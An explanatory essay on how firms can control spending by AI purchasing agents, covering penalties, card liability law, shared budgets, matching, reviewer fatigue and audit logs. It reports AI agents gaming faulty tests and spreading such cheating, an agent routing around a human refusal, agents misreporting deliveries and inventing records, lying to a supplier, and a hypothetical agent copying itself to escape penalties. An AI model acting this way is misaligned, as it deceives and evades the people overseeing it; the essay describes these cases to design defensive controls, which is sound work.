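Employers commonly make employees sign a cardholder agreement before they get a card. The employee promises to buy only for work, keep receipts and repay any personal charges, and accepts that misuse can lead to discipline.

GSA SmartPay's *Lesson 11*, a training page for federal cardholders, lists consequences for misuse ranging from counselling and reprimands to dismissal and prosecution. Cardholders are personally liable to the government for non-government purchases and for unauthorised charges by anyone they allow to use the account.

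The U.S. Congress' *Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012* (2012) requires agencies to deduct the cost of bad purchases from the employee's salary if necessary, and to include dismissal among their penalties where appropriate. OMB's *Appendix B to Circular No. A-123* (2019) supplies a sample notice for these deductions.

Consequences vary a lot in practice. In the cases that GAO published in 2008, the Forest Service employee who wrote cheques to her boyfriend got 21 months in prison and had to repay everything. The Interior Department employee who took cash advances resigned before any discipline, and the bank sought repayment from them. The postmaster repaid the dating-site charges but faced no discipline for them, although he lost his position after a separate inquiry into pornography on a government computer. Nobody took action over the Land Cruiser. A cardholder who had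 heard only about that case would estimate F as close to zero.

Penalties can also fall on the person who approves the bill. In *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007), GAO refused to release a certifying officer at a defence logistics centre from personal liability for $402.81 in improper charges on card bills he had approved. The four charges were two restaurant lunches totalling $360, disposable coffee cups for $22.81 and a $20 late fee.

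GAO could have relieved the official of liability if he had acted in good faith, no law specifically banned the payments, and the government had received value for them. It found that he hadn't acted in good faith, because the local card rules banned food, an earlier audit had faulted him over coffee cups, and he had approved a late fee without any supporting document.

The agency's rules also seemed to bar officers from disputing improper charges if the bank was entitled to payment. GAO rejected that reading because an officer who is liable for a payment must be able to question it.

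### What does an AI agent have to lose?

An AI agent has no wage, career or liberty to lose, so F is zero and better detection can't make up for that. But G is usually zero too, because the agent has no personal use for what it buys. In the Agent Money Benchmark, most failures were duplicate payments and overpayments, which brought the agent nothing. Deterrence doesn't prevent such errors very well in people either, though a worried employee may take more care.

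Some of the behaviour in Andon Labs' simulations looks more like calculated misuse, such as lying to a supplier to get cheaper sodas. Several recent papers argue that penalties could influence software that pursues goals in this way.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent, by definition, behaves in ways that tend to bring about particular results, whether or not it feels anything. A penalty that puts those results at risk could therefore change what the agent does. The paper makes this argument in reply to the objection that penalties work through fear and pain, which software lacks.

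*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that belongs to humans. If humans can threaten it with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access, it may be able to make more paperclips by buying the zinc than by stealing it. This is much the same as Becker's condition, with gains and losses measured in paperclips instead of money. The threat is believable only if the theft would harm people more than carrying out the sanction would.

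The argument is a theoretical model that assumes the AI has a stable goal, knows about the sanction and takes it into account. The agent that ordered 3,000 gloves for a small café apparently couldn't keep track of its own orders, so it probably couldn't have weighed a penalty for repeating one. A firm could test whether threats work by giving an agent the same purchasing tasks with and without a warning that it will lose its card if it makes mistakes. The firm should also check whether the warning leads the agent to hide mistakes, since an agent that tries to keep its card has a reason to do so, and hiding them lowers p.

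Another idea is to give AI agents something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring them to have registered capital or insurance to pay for damage. This follows the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and that capped the master's liability. Such a fund would reassure suppliers. But if a firm puts $5,000 into its agent's fund, the firm bears the loss, so the fund mainly gives the firm a reason to be careful.

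The paper also warns that a penalized agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another to escape its debts. In an ordinary firm, the more likely problem is that an employee would connect the same model to a new card. A ban therefore has to cover the model and its settings as well as the card number.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists tougher sanctions, including disabling or destroying an agent, but says that designing them is difficult. It also discusses building agents that treat the law as binding and obey it even without the threat of sanctions. That would be a better answer for purchasing too, if developers can do it reliably.

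### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

The penalty can fall on the firm, the employee who deployed the agent, or the supplier of the AI model. Who should bear it depends on who could have prevented the loss.

A firm can reasonably hold an employee responsible for giving an agent a $5,000 limit to buy a $240 pump and ignoring the alerts that follow. This is much less reasonable if the employee set sensible limits and the agent made a mistake. If the agent makes 1,000 purchases a month at $240 each and wastes the money on 1% of them, an employee who had to cover the losses would owe $2,400 a month. Some employees would protect themselves by checking every purchase, but at six minutes each and $48 an hour, this would cost the firm $4,800 a month to avoid $2,400 of losses. Others would refuse to use the agent.

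Blaming careful people also weakens the incentive to be careful, a point Stigler makes about convicting the innocent. Suppose an employee could save $500 worth of work by not supervising an agent properly, but would then have a 10% chance of being punished. If careful employees are never punished, a penalty above $5,000 is enough to deter carelessness. If careful employees have a 4% chance of being punished for errors they couldn't prevent, carelessness adds only six percentage points to the risk, and the penalty has to exceed $8,333.

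GAO's reasoning about the coffee cups suggests that a fairer test is whether the person had good reason to doubt the purchase and the power to stop it. Someone who gets a list of 1,000 charges at the end of the month has little reason to doubt any one of them and little power to stop it.

The firm normally bears the loss when an agent misspends, which gives it a reason to choose a good model and set tight limits. It has no such reason when the agent cheats suppliers, because the firm then profits. To deter that, suppliers would need to be able to recover their losses from the firm, or regulators would need to be able to fine it.

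Firms that use a model cannot retrain it, but its supplier can correct a fault for all of them at once. If 1,000 firms each lost $2,400 a month to the same fault, a supplier that had to refund them would owe $2.4 million a month and have a strong reason to fix it. The supplier would presumably charge more to cover refunds, and firms with full refunds would have less reason to set spending limits. A partial refund of, say, 80% would give both the supplier and the firms a financial reason to prevent losses.

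A firm can also use a model's results to decide whether the model keeps its authority. Stigler treats setting a penalty as statistical inference, in which a court estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of past behaviour. This inference should work better for software, because a firm can test a model on hundreds of purchases before trusting it with larger ones.

Suppose a firm thoroughly checks 100 purchases and withdraws the agent's card if three or more are wrong. A model with a true error rate of 1% would lose its card about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% about 88% of the time. At 15 minutes per purchase, the test costs $1,200. If the agent makes 1,000 purchases a month at $240 each, the worse model would make 40 more wrong purchases a month, worth $9,600, so the test is easily worthwhile.

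This is selection rather than deterrence. Dismissing an employee may warn the others, but withdrawing one model's card doesn't change how another model behaves, though the first model's supplier may notice the lost business. The test result may also become invalid when the supplier updates the model. And the calculation treats errors as independent, which they won't be if a dishonest seller targets the agent.

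### Who bears the loss when a delegate overspends?

Whether the firm can pass a loss to the bank or the seller depends largely on the delegate's authority. Actual authority is what the firm has told the delegate to do, and implied authority covers whatever reasonably goes with those instructions, such as buying a hose to fit a pump the firm asked for. Apparent authority is what an outsider can reasonably infer from the firm's own conduct.

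Suppose a firm tells the technician to spend no more than $240, but gives him a card with a $1,000 limit, and he buys $600 of tools. He had no actual authority to spend that much. But the seller saw a valid company card and the bank approved the charge, so the technician probably had apparent authority, and the firm has to pay. The firm might not have to pay if the seller knew about the $240 limit.

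US credit card rules follow the same idea. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of the federal Regulation Z, defines unauthorised use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. For a company card, the cardholder can be the company. It is normally liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. But if it gives the card to an employee who exceeds their authority, it is liable for the whole charge, unless it has told the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

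Telling the technician to stop is therefore not enough. The firm also has to tell the bank.

If a business card is lost or stolen, the employee generally can't be liable for more than $50, according to *Does the Truth in Lending Act apply to credit cards*, a US bank regulator's help page. A firm with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms for its own liability, so larger firms may have less protection than the $50 limit suggests, though their employees keep it.

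Many company card programmes also include insurance against employee misuse, often called a liability waiver. It typically covers charges that brought the firm no benefit, on condition that the firm dismisses the employee, cancels the card and reports the loss promptly. This gives the firm a financial reason to carry out its threat of dismissal. A firm can't dismiss software the way it dismisses an employee, so it should check whether the policy covers AI agents before relying on it.

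### Can software commit a firm to a purchase?

Software has been able to make binding contracts for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A 2000 federal law also protects such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

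These laws make it hard for a firm to escape a contract just because no human placed the order. They are less helpful when an AI agent does something its instructions ruled out. The lawmakers mostly had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders filters when stock runs low. A 2024 United Nations model law deals with unexpected actions more directly, suggesting that a seller shouldn't be able to rely on an automated action if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it. An order for 1,000 pumps from a firm that normally buys one might qualify. But the model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

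*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "legal attribution gap" for the uncertainty over who answers for an AI agent. It cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a US case from the same year, in which a court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which supplied AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The first case suggests that firms can't blame their software, and the second that a supplier may sometimes share the blame. Neither case involved an AI agent making purchases.

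No court seems to have settled how the card rules apply when one does. There are reasonable arguments on both sides:

| What happens | Why the firm might have to pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its instructions | The firm supplied the card, as it would to a coworker | The rule refers to a person, and software isn't one |
| A seller tricks the agent into paying | The firm chose to give the agent a card | Regulation Z counts transactions started through fraud as unauthorised |
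| The agent pays after the firm has cancelled the request | The firm didn't tell the issuer | The seller knew about the cancellation |

The firm probably has the weaker case in the first row, because courts could treat the agent as the firm's tool and hold the firm responsible without considering authority. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability as an open legal question. Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it does, even without being at fault.

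### What do card terms cover in 2026?

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms of service, compared six payment and AI companies in June. It found that terms written for people governed agents' purchases, and that nobody had clearly divided liability for unwanted purchases among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

On Ramp, for example, an agent needs no identity of its own and buys with the cards, funds and permissions of the employee who connected it, according to Ramp's *Payments*. Under Ramp's terms, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, the customer company decides who is an authorised user and must allow only genuine business expenses. The company will therefore probably pay for the agent's mistakes, and it can easily blame the employee. Federal cardholders are personally liable if they let someone else "use" the account, so if they used agents in this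 way, someone would have to decide whether this counted.

Banks have an interest in treating an agent like a person the customer trusted with the card. CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, argues that a customer who gives payment credentials to another person may be liable for purchases the customer didn't intend, and that the legal limit on liability for unauthorised transactions may not apply when agents are involved.

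Merchants have a different worry, that they will bear the loss when a charge is disputed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer generally refunds an unauthorised charge first, then passes the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised it. It is unclear what would count as proof when an AI agent placed the order. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) adds that customers who merely dislike an agent's choice may claim that the goods weren't delivered as agreed. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that make the agent's payment platform bear such losses, but small ones often can't. Goodwin is describing consumers' rights, however. Most of Regulation Z doesn't cover business cards, so a firm that regrets its agent's choice has to rely on its card agreement and the merchant's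 returns policy.

American Express has promised to cover some mistaken purchases by AI agents. The company's *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as a future service. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a purchase intent that the customer has authenticated, and the customer must first try to return the item. American Express would then cover a purchase that differs from the stated intent, along with other reasonable charges that the error caused.

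Claims may fail if the intent is subjective, such as a request for the "best" item. An instruction to buy one pump of a named model for no more than $240 would therefore be much easier to claim on than one to buy a good pump at a reasonable price. Even then, the protection would apply only if the agent departed from the instruction, so the firm would still bear the loss if it had told the agent to buy a pump the building didn't need.

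## Which other controls carry over from employees to AI agents?

Penalties do little to deter an AI agent, so a firm has to rely more on preventing bad purchases and quickly finding any that go through. Most of the controls on employees' cards can help, but each rests on an assumption about people that may not be true of software.

| Control | Assumption about people | True of AI agents? | Change needed |
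|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | A buyer can make only so many purchases a day | No | One running budget for all copies |
| Approved sellers | The buyer knows who the seller is | Partly | Check the payee's account, not just its name |
| Segregation of duties | Two people make different mistakes | Not if both are the same model | Fixed code or a person as the second party |
| Three-way match | Comparing documents takes a clerk's time | Mostly not | Match every order before paying |
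| Human approval | The approver reads each request | Only if there are few | Ask rarely and show what matters |
| Reasonableness | The buyer knows what the employer would accept | Partly | Written caps that the model can tighten but not loosen |
| Audit | Several people leave separate records | Often not | Records that the agent can't write |

### Spending limits and approved sellers

A single-transaction limit works fairly well on employees because shopping takes time. If a technician can make ten purchases on a busy day, a $1,000 limit on each charge keeps that day's spending to $10,000 at most. An AI agent can pay every few seconds, and a firm can run many copies of it at once. Twenty copies that each make one $5 payment a minute would spend $48,000 in eight hours.

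The firm therefore needs a limit on the running total of an agent's spending, across every copy of the agent and every card. Otherwise the separate limits add up, as they do for ten cardholders in one office. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payment systems for AI agents, describes rules that take account of what an agent has already spent.

Copies of an AI agent can also overspend a shared budget if they buy at the same time. Suppose $100 is left and two copies each want an $80 part. If both check the balance before either pays, both see enough money and the firm spends $160. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, which sells payment controls, recommends reserving the money before paying. The budget system deducts $80 when the first copy asks, so the second copy finds only $20 and has to stop. If the first purchase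 falls through, the system puts the $80 back.

A shared budget also makes splitting a purchase less useful, because two $500 charges use as much of it as one $1,000 charge. The firm should still add up charges to the same seller over several days, because an agent could otherwise split an order to stay under an approval threshold.

It is also sensible to limit the number of sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many can run at once and shutting each one down after a set time. Without these limits, a sub-agent that someone forgot to stop could keep spending money meant for other work.

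Lists of approved sellers carry over with a smaller change. A technician who has bought from City Pumps for years knows where the shop is and who works there, but an AI agent may have only a name and a payment address. The Agent Money Benchmark included fake payees that resembled real ones. The list should therefore include each seller's payment account, and a person should check the first payment to any new account.

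*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that does both. Its eight fixed checks also cover the size of the payment, the time of day and the remaining budget, and any payment that fails a check goes to a person. The system reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's description, and it keeps the budget records where the agent can't edit them. Wang designed it for digital currencies, but these are good precautions for cards too. Wang's target, which is still a hypothesis to test, is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5% of legitimate ones.

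### Can one AI agent check another?

Purchasing cards already weakened segregation of duties. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers barred any one person from initiating, approving, funding and receiving the same purchase, but it exempted cardholders because it considered the approving official's monthly review enough separation.

A second person is a useful check partly because they are unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Two copies of one AI model may well make the same mistake, and different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared about 350 models on one set of questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. It also found more agreement between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. A firm that buys a better model as the checker might therefore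 get less independence than it expects.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The forecasting models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and neither test involved purchases.

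An AI checker catches fewer bad purchases if it shares the purchasing agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes eight bad purchases a month, and the checker normally misses 10% of them. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, about 0.8 bad purchases get through each month. But if four of the eight come from a shared blind spot, the checker misses all four, plus about 0.4 of the others. The total is then 4.4, more than five times as many.

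AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to get past the test.

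Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record (34%) went on to cheat. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat. Whether an agent cheats also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

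All of these tasks were programming problems, so nobody knows how readily bad purchasing habits spread. But the results suggest two simple precautions. If an agent tries to split a $1,800 order into two charges of $900, the firm should keep the rejected attempt in a log that auditors can read but other buying agents can't. It should also start each purchase in a new conversation. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% for agents that started with an empty record.

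The firm should also be careful what it tells an agent about the checks. When agents working alone were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. Telling an agent that "the system accepts any charge under $200" might have a similar effect.

Fixed code is usually the best second party for anything a firm can express as a rule, such as a price, a budget or a list of sellers. Its rules don't change in response to a seller's arguments or other agents' behavior. A person is better at deciding whether the building needs a pump at all. A model from another developer can help with cases that are too numerous for people and too varied for code, but a firm shouldn't count it as a fully independent check.

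### Matching becomes cheap again

Companies dropped the three-way match for card purchases to save staff time. Software can compare two records at almost no cost, and an AI agent's orders are already digital.

Duplicate payments and above-list prices accounted for 110 of the 175 failed runs in the benchmark, which is a strong reason to bring back matching. Agents accepted inflated quotes in 60 of 343 cases. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before payment. Simple code can do this by comparing each quote with the seller's price list and the firm's past payments.

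Matching an order to its invoice works only if the agent doesn't control both. Suppose a seller lists a pump at $240 but quotes the agent $270. If the agent copies $270 onto the order, the order will match the invoice and the payment will go through. The price on the order should come from the seller's published list or from the person who asked for the pump.

Good matching also needs better data than a card statement contains. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit that searched Veterans Affairs card charges for those with the same date, seller, card number and amount. The audit found 1.8 million potential duplicate payments, worth more than $400 million. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 450,000 hours, and many were probably legitimate repeat purchases. An AI agent can attach a unique number to every order, which employees could also do but would find tedious.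 Two $240 charges are then separate purchases if their order numbers differ, and probably a double billing if the numbers match.

Software has done less to reduce the cost of confirming delivery. If the agent buys a data file, code can check that the file arrived and covers the right companies, but a person has to open the box to check a pump. Suppose this takes two minutes, which costs $1.60 at $48 an hour, and 1% of deliveries are missing or wrong. If the firm can recover the full price of a bad delivery, checking is worthwhile only for items that cost more than $160.

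Federal rules already make a similar concession for cheap items. The Department of Defense's *Governmentwide Commercial Purchase Card Guidebook* (2025) lets officials approve the bill for a micropurchase before anyone confirms that everything arrived. Cardholders and officials must track these purchases and settle them within 45 days of the invoice. A firm with an AI agent could similarly match every price before payment and confirm delivery of the more expensive items afterwards.

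### Human approval wears down with volume

Card programmes depend heavily on the approving official, who often had too much to read even before AI. In 2004 GAO told the Senate about an official at one Defense Department unit who was responsible for 1,526 cardholders and certified bills covering over 700 of their statements a month. The department's current guidebook recommends finishing this review within five days of the end of the billing cycle. An official who spent five eight-hour days on nothing else would have less than three and a half minutes for each statement.

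AI agents can produce far more requests than that. The best evidence on how people respond comes from Claude Code, an AI programming tool that used to ask its users' permission before many actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

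Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check let through. However, Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A manager with a limited budget might read a $5,000 purchase request more carefully than the testers did.

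*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a person who gets five requests reads them all, while a person who gets 300 requests clicks "approve" on a harmful one near the end. The paper is based on a model of fatigue, not observations of people, but the testers' results are consistent with it.

A firm can keep reviewers from tiring by asking them to approve fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. It also mentions research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. A dishonest seller might try this by sending an agent 50 invoices with trivial errors before a large false one. A firm can defend itself by limiting how many exceptions from one seller go to a reviewer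 each day, and pausing purchases from that seller once it reaches the limit.

Approval requests also have to give the reviewer enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that poor user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A purchasing request with the same flaw would be "Pay invoice 8841?" A better request would show that the order is for 3,000 gloves, that the café has a handful of staff, and that the last order was for 200.

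Asking people to approve plans instead of single actions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests. This could mean that they reviewed plans more carefully, or only that they had stronger opinions about them. Either way, one decision on a week's shopping list is less tiring than 90 decisions on separate charges.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many they catch. They also recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving a request or have targets for how many they process.

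### Written caps or the model's judgement?

Employees usually have some idea of what their employer would consider excessive. They know what is in the storeroom and whether the firm is short of money. An AI agent may know neither, so it can stay within every limit and still make a purchase that makes no sense, like the café's gloves.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent found another way to continue. If a firm's software declines the purchase of a $400 pump, the agent might look for another card or seller. It would be safer for a refusal to end the task until a person reopens it.

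A written cap of $300 for a pump is easy to enforce, but it allows the agent to pay $280 for one that costs $240 elsewhere. A model can compare ten sellers in a few minutes and notice that the quote is high. But it can also accept a bad reason for paying more, just as the model running Anthropic's AI shop accepted customers' bad reasons for discounts.

A firm can get the benefits of both by letting the model tighten the rules but never loosen them. The model could turn down the $280 quote without asking anyone. If every pump under $300 were out of stock, it could recommend one at $320, but a person would have to approve it.

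Written procedures can improve the model's judgement within the cap. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic made the AI shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before answering new product requests. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but more realistic. Anthropic considered this one of the most effective changes to the shop, while the AI chief executive may have made things worse.

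Spending caps have to be written in advance, and people aren't very good at predicting what an agent will do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote permission rules in advance with people who approved actions as they came up. In the first sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's unwanted behaviour, though only 16 people in this sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper also reports that people who decided case by case approved 40% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A firm could improve its caps by first testing them on last year's card purchases, to see which good purchases they would have blocked and which bad ones they would have let through.

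### Complete logs, but not independent ones

Auditors of federal purchase cards have spent much of their time looking for missing documents. Auditing AI agents should be easier, because software can record every search, quote and payment at little cost. An auditor could use the log to check whether the agent compared four suppliers or took the first result. A similar log could have exposed the Homeland Security cardholder's request for two "higher priced" quotes.

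But part of the log is the agent's own account of what it did. In the Agent Money Benchmark, ten runs failed mainly because the expense report was wrong. In some other runs, the agent reported a failed delivery as received. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its actions. An auditor should check an AI agent's explanation just as they would check an employee's.

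Agreement between agents isn't good evidence either. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In 2025 one model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file named as if it were the list, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the names, although people repeatedly told them there weren't any. A delivery record could go wrong in the same way if one agent created it and another relied on it.

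The firm should verify an agent's purchases, like an employee's, with records from the seller, the bank and whoever received the goods. Each copy of the agent also needs its own identity in the log. If an agent buys with an employee's card and login, an auditor may not be able to tell which of them made a purchase.

### An AI agent with $20,000 a month

Suppose a maintenance department gives an AI agent $20,000 a month for parts and supplies. The agent makes 400 purchases, spread evenly over 30 days. Of these, 380 are small and average $30, and 20 are larger and average $430. The department could combine the controls like this:

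| Control | Setting | Staff cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1,000 a day and $20,000 a month, shared by all copies | Almost none |
| Approved sellers | A person checks the first payment to a new account | Small, if new sellers are rare |
| Matching | Code checks the price, quantity and order number before payment; 5% of orders need a person for 15 minutes | $240 |
| Delivery | Someone spends two minutes confirming each of the 20 larger purchases | $32 |
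| Approval | A person spends six minutes on each purchase above $200 | $96 |
| Random review | 15 purchases a week, at 15 minutes each | $720 |

All the amounts are invented, including the $48 an hour for staff time. The daily budget is 50% more than the $667 the agent spends on an average day, which leaves some room for busy days. If all 20 of the larger purchases are above $200, the approver reviews only the 5% of purchases that make up 43% of the spending. Approving all 400 purchases would take 40 hours and cost $1,920, and the approver might stop reading them before the end.

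Now suppose something goes badly wrong on a Monday, and every purchase after that is worthless. If the department notices and stops the agent after seven days, the most it can lose is

$1,000 × 7 = $7,000

More generally, the maximum loss is the daily budget multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the agent. If the department waited for a monthly statement, it could lose the whole $20,000. Halving either the budget or the delay halves the maximum loss, but a smaller budget would also block legitimate purchases.

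The $7,000 cap holds only if the budget counts everything the agent commits the firm to. If an agent signs a one-year contract, the firm can lose more than the agent pays that week. On some cards, sellers can also collect 15% more than the approved amount for an online purchase, which would raise the maximum to $8,050.

Random review makes the seven-day delay realistic. If every purchase is bad, the first one a reviewer checks will reveal the problem. If only 10% are bad, 15 checks in the first week have a 79% chance of finding at least one. The department may take longer to notice this smaller problem, but it loses money more slowly, at most about $100 a day if the bad purchases are average in size.

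After four weeks, the reviewers have examined 60 purchases. Suppose they were all fine. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or a bit less than 5%. The department can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 purchases had been bad, the upper limit would be about 8%.

A clean result offers limited reassurance, because a 5% error rate would still mean 20 bad purchases a month, worth $1,000 at the average price. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean checks and cost $3,600. That cost would be hard to justify all at once for $50 purchases, but the department can accumulate the checks gradually, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same.

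These reviews help the department decide how much checking it needs, though they cost more than they recover. Each costs $12, almost a quarter as much as the average purchase. After 60 clean checks, the department could reasonably cut the reviews from 15 a week to four. It would still notice a complete failure within a week, but its chance of detecting a 10% error rate in that time would fall to 34%.

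With four reviews a week, the staff cost of all the controls falls from $1,088 a month to $560, or $1.40 per purchase. This excludes software. The controls cover this staff cost if they save at least 2.8% of the agent's spending. They would probably save that much if the model pays every repeat charge and often meets sellers who ask for one. If the model rarely makes payment errors, the department might save money by reviewing even fewer purchases, but it should keep the daily budget and the list of sellers, which cost almost nothing.
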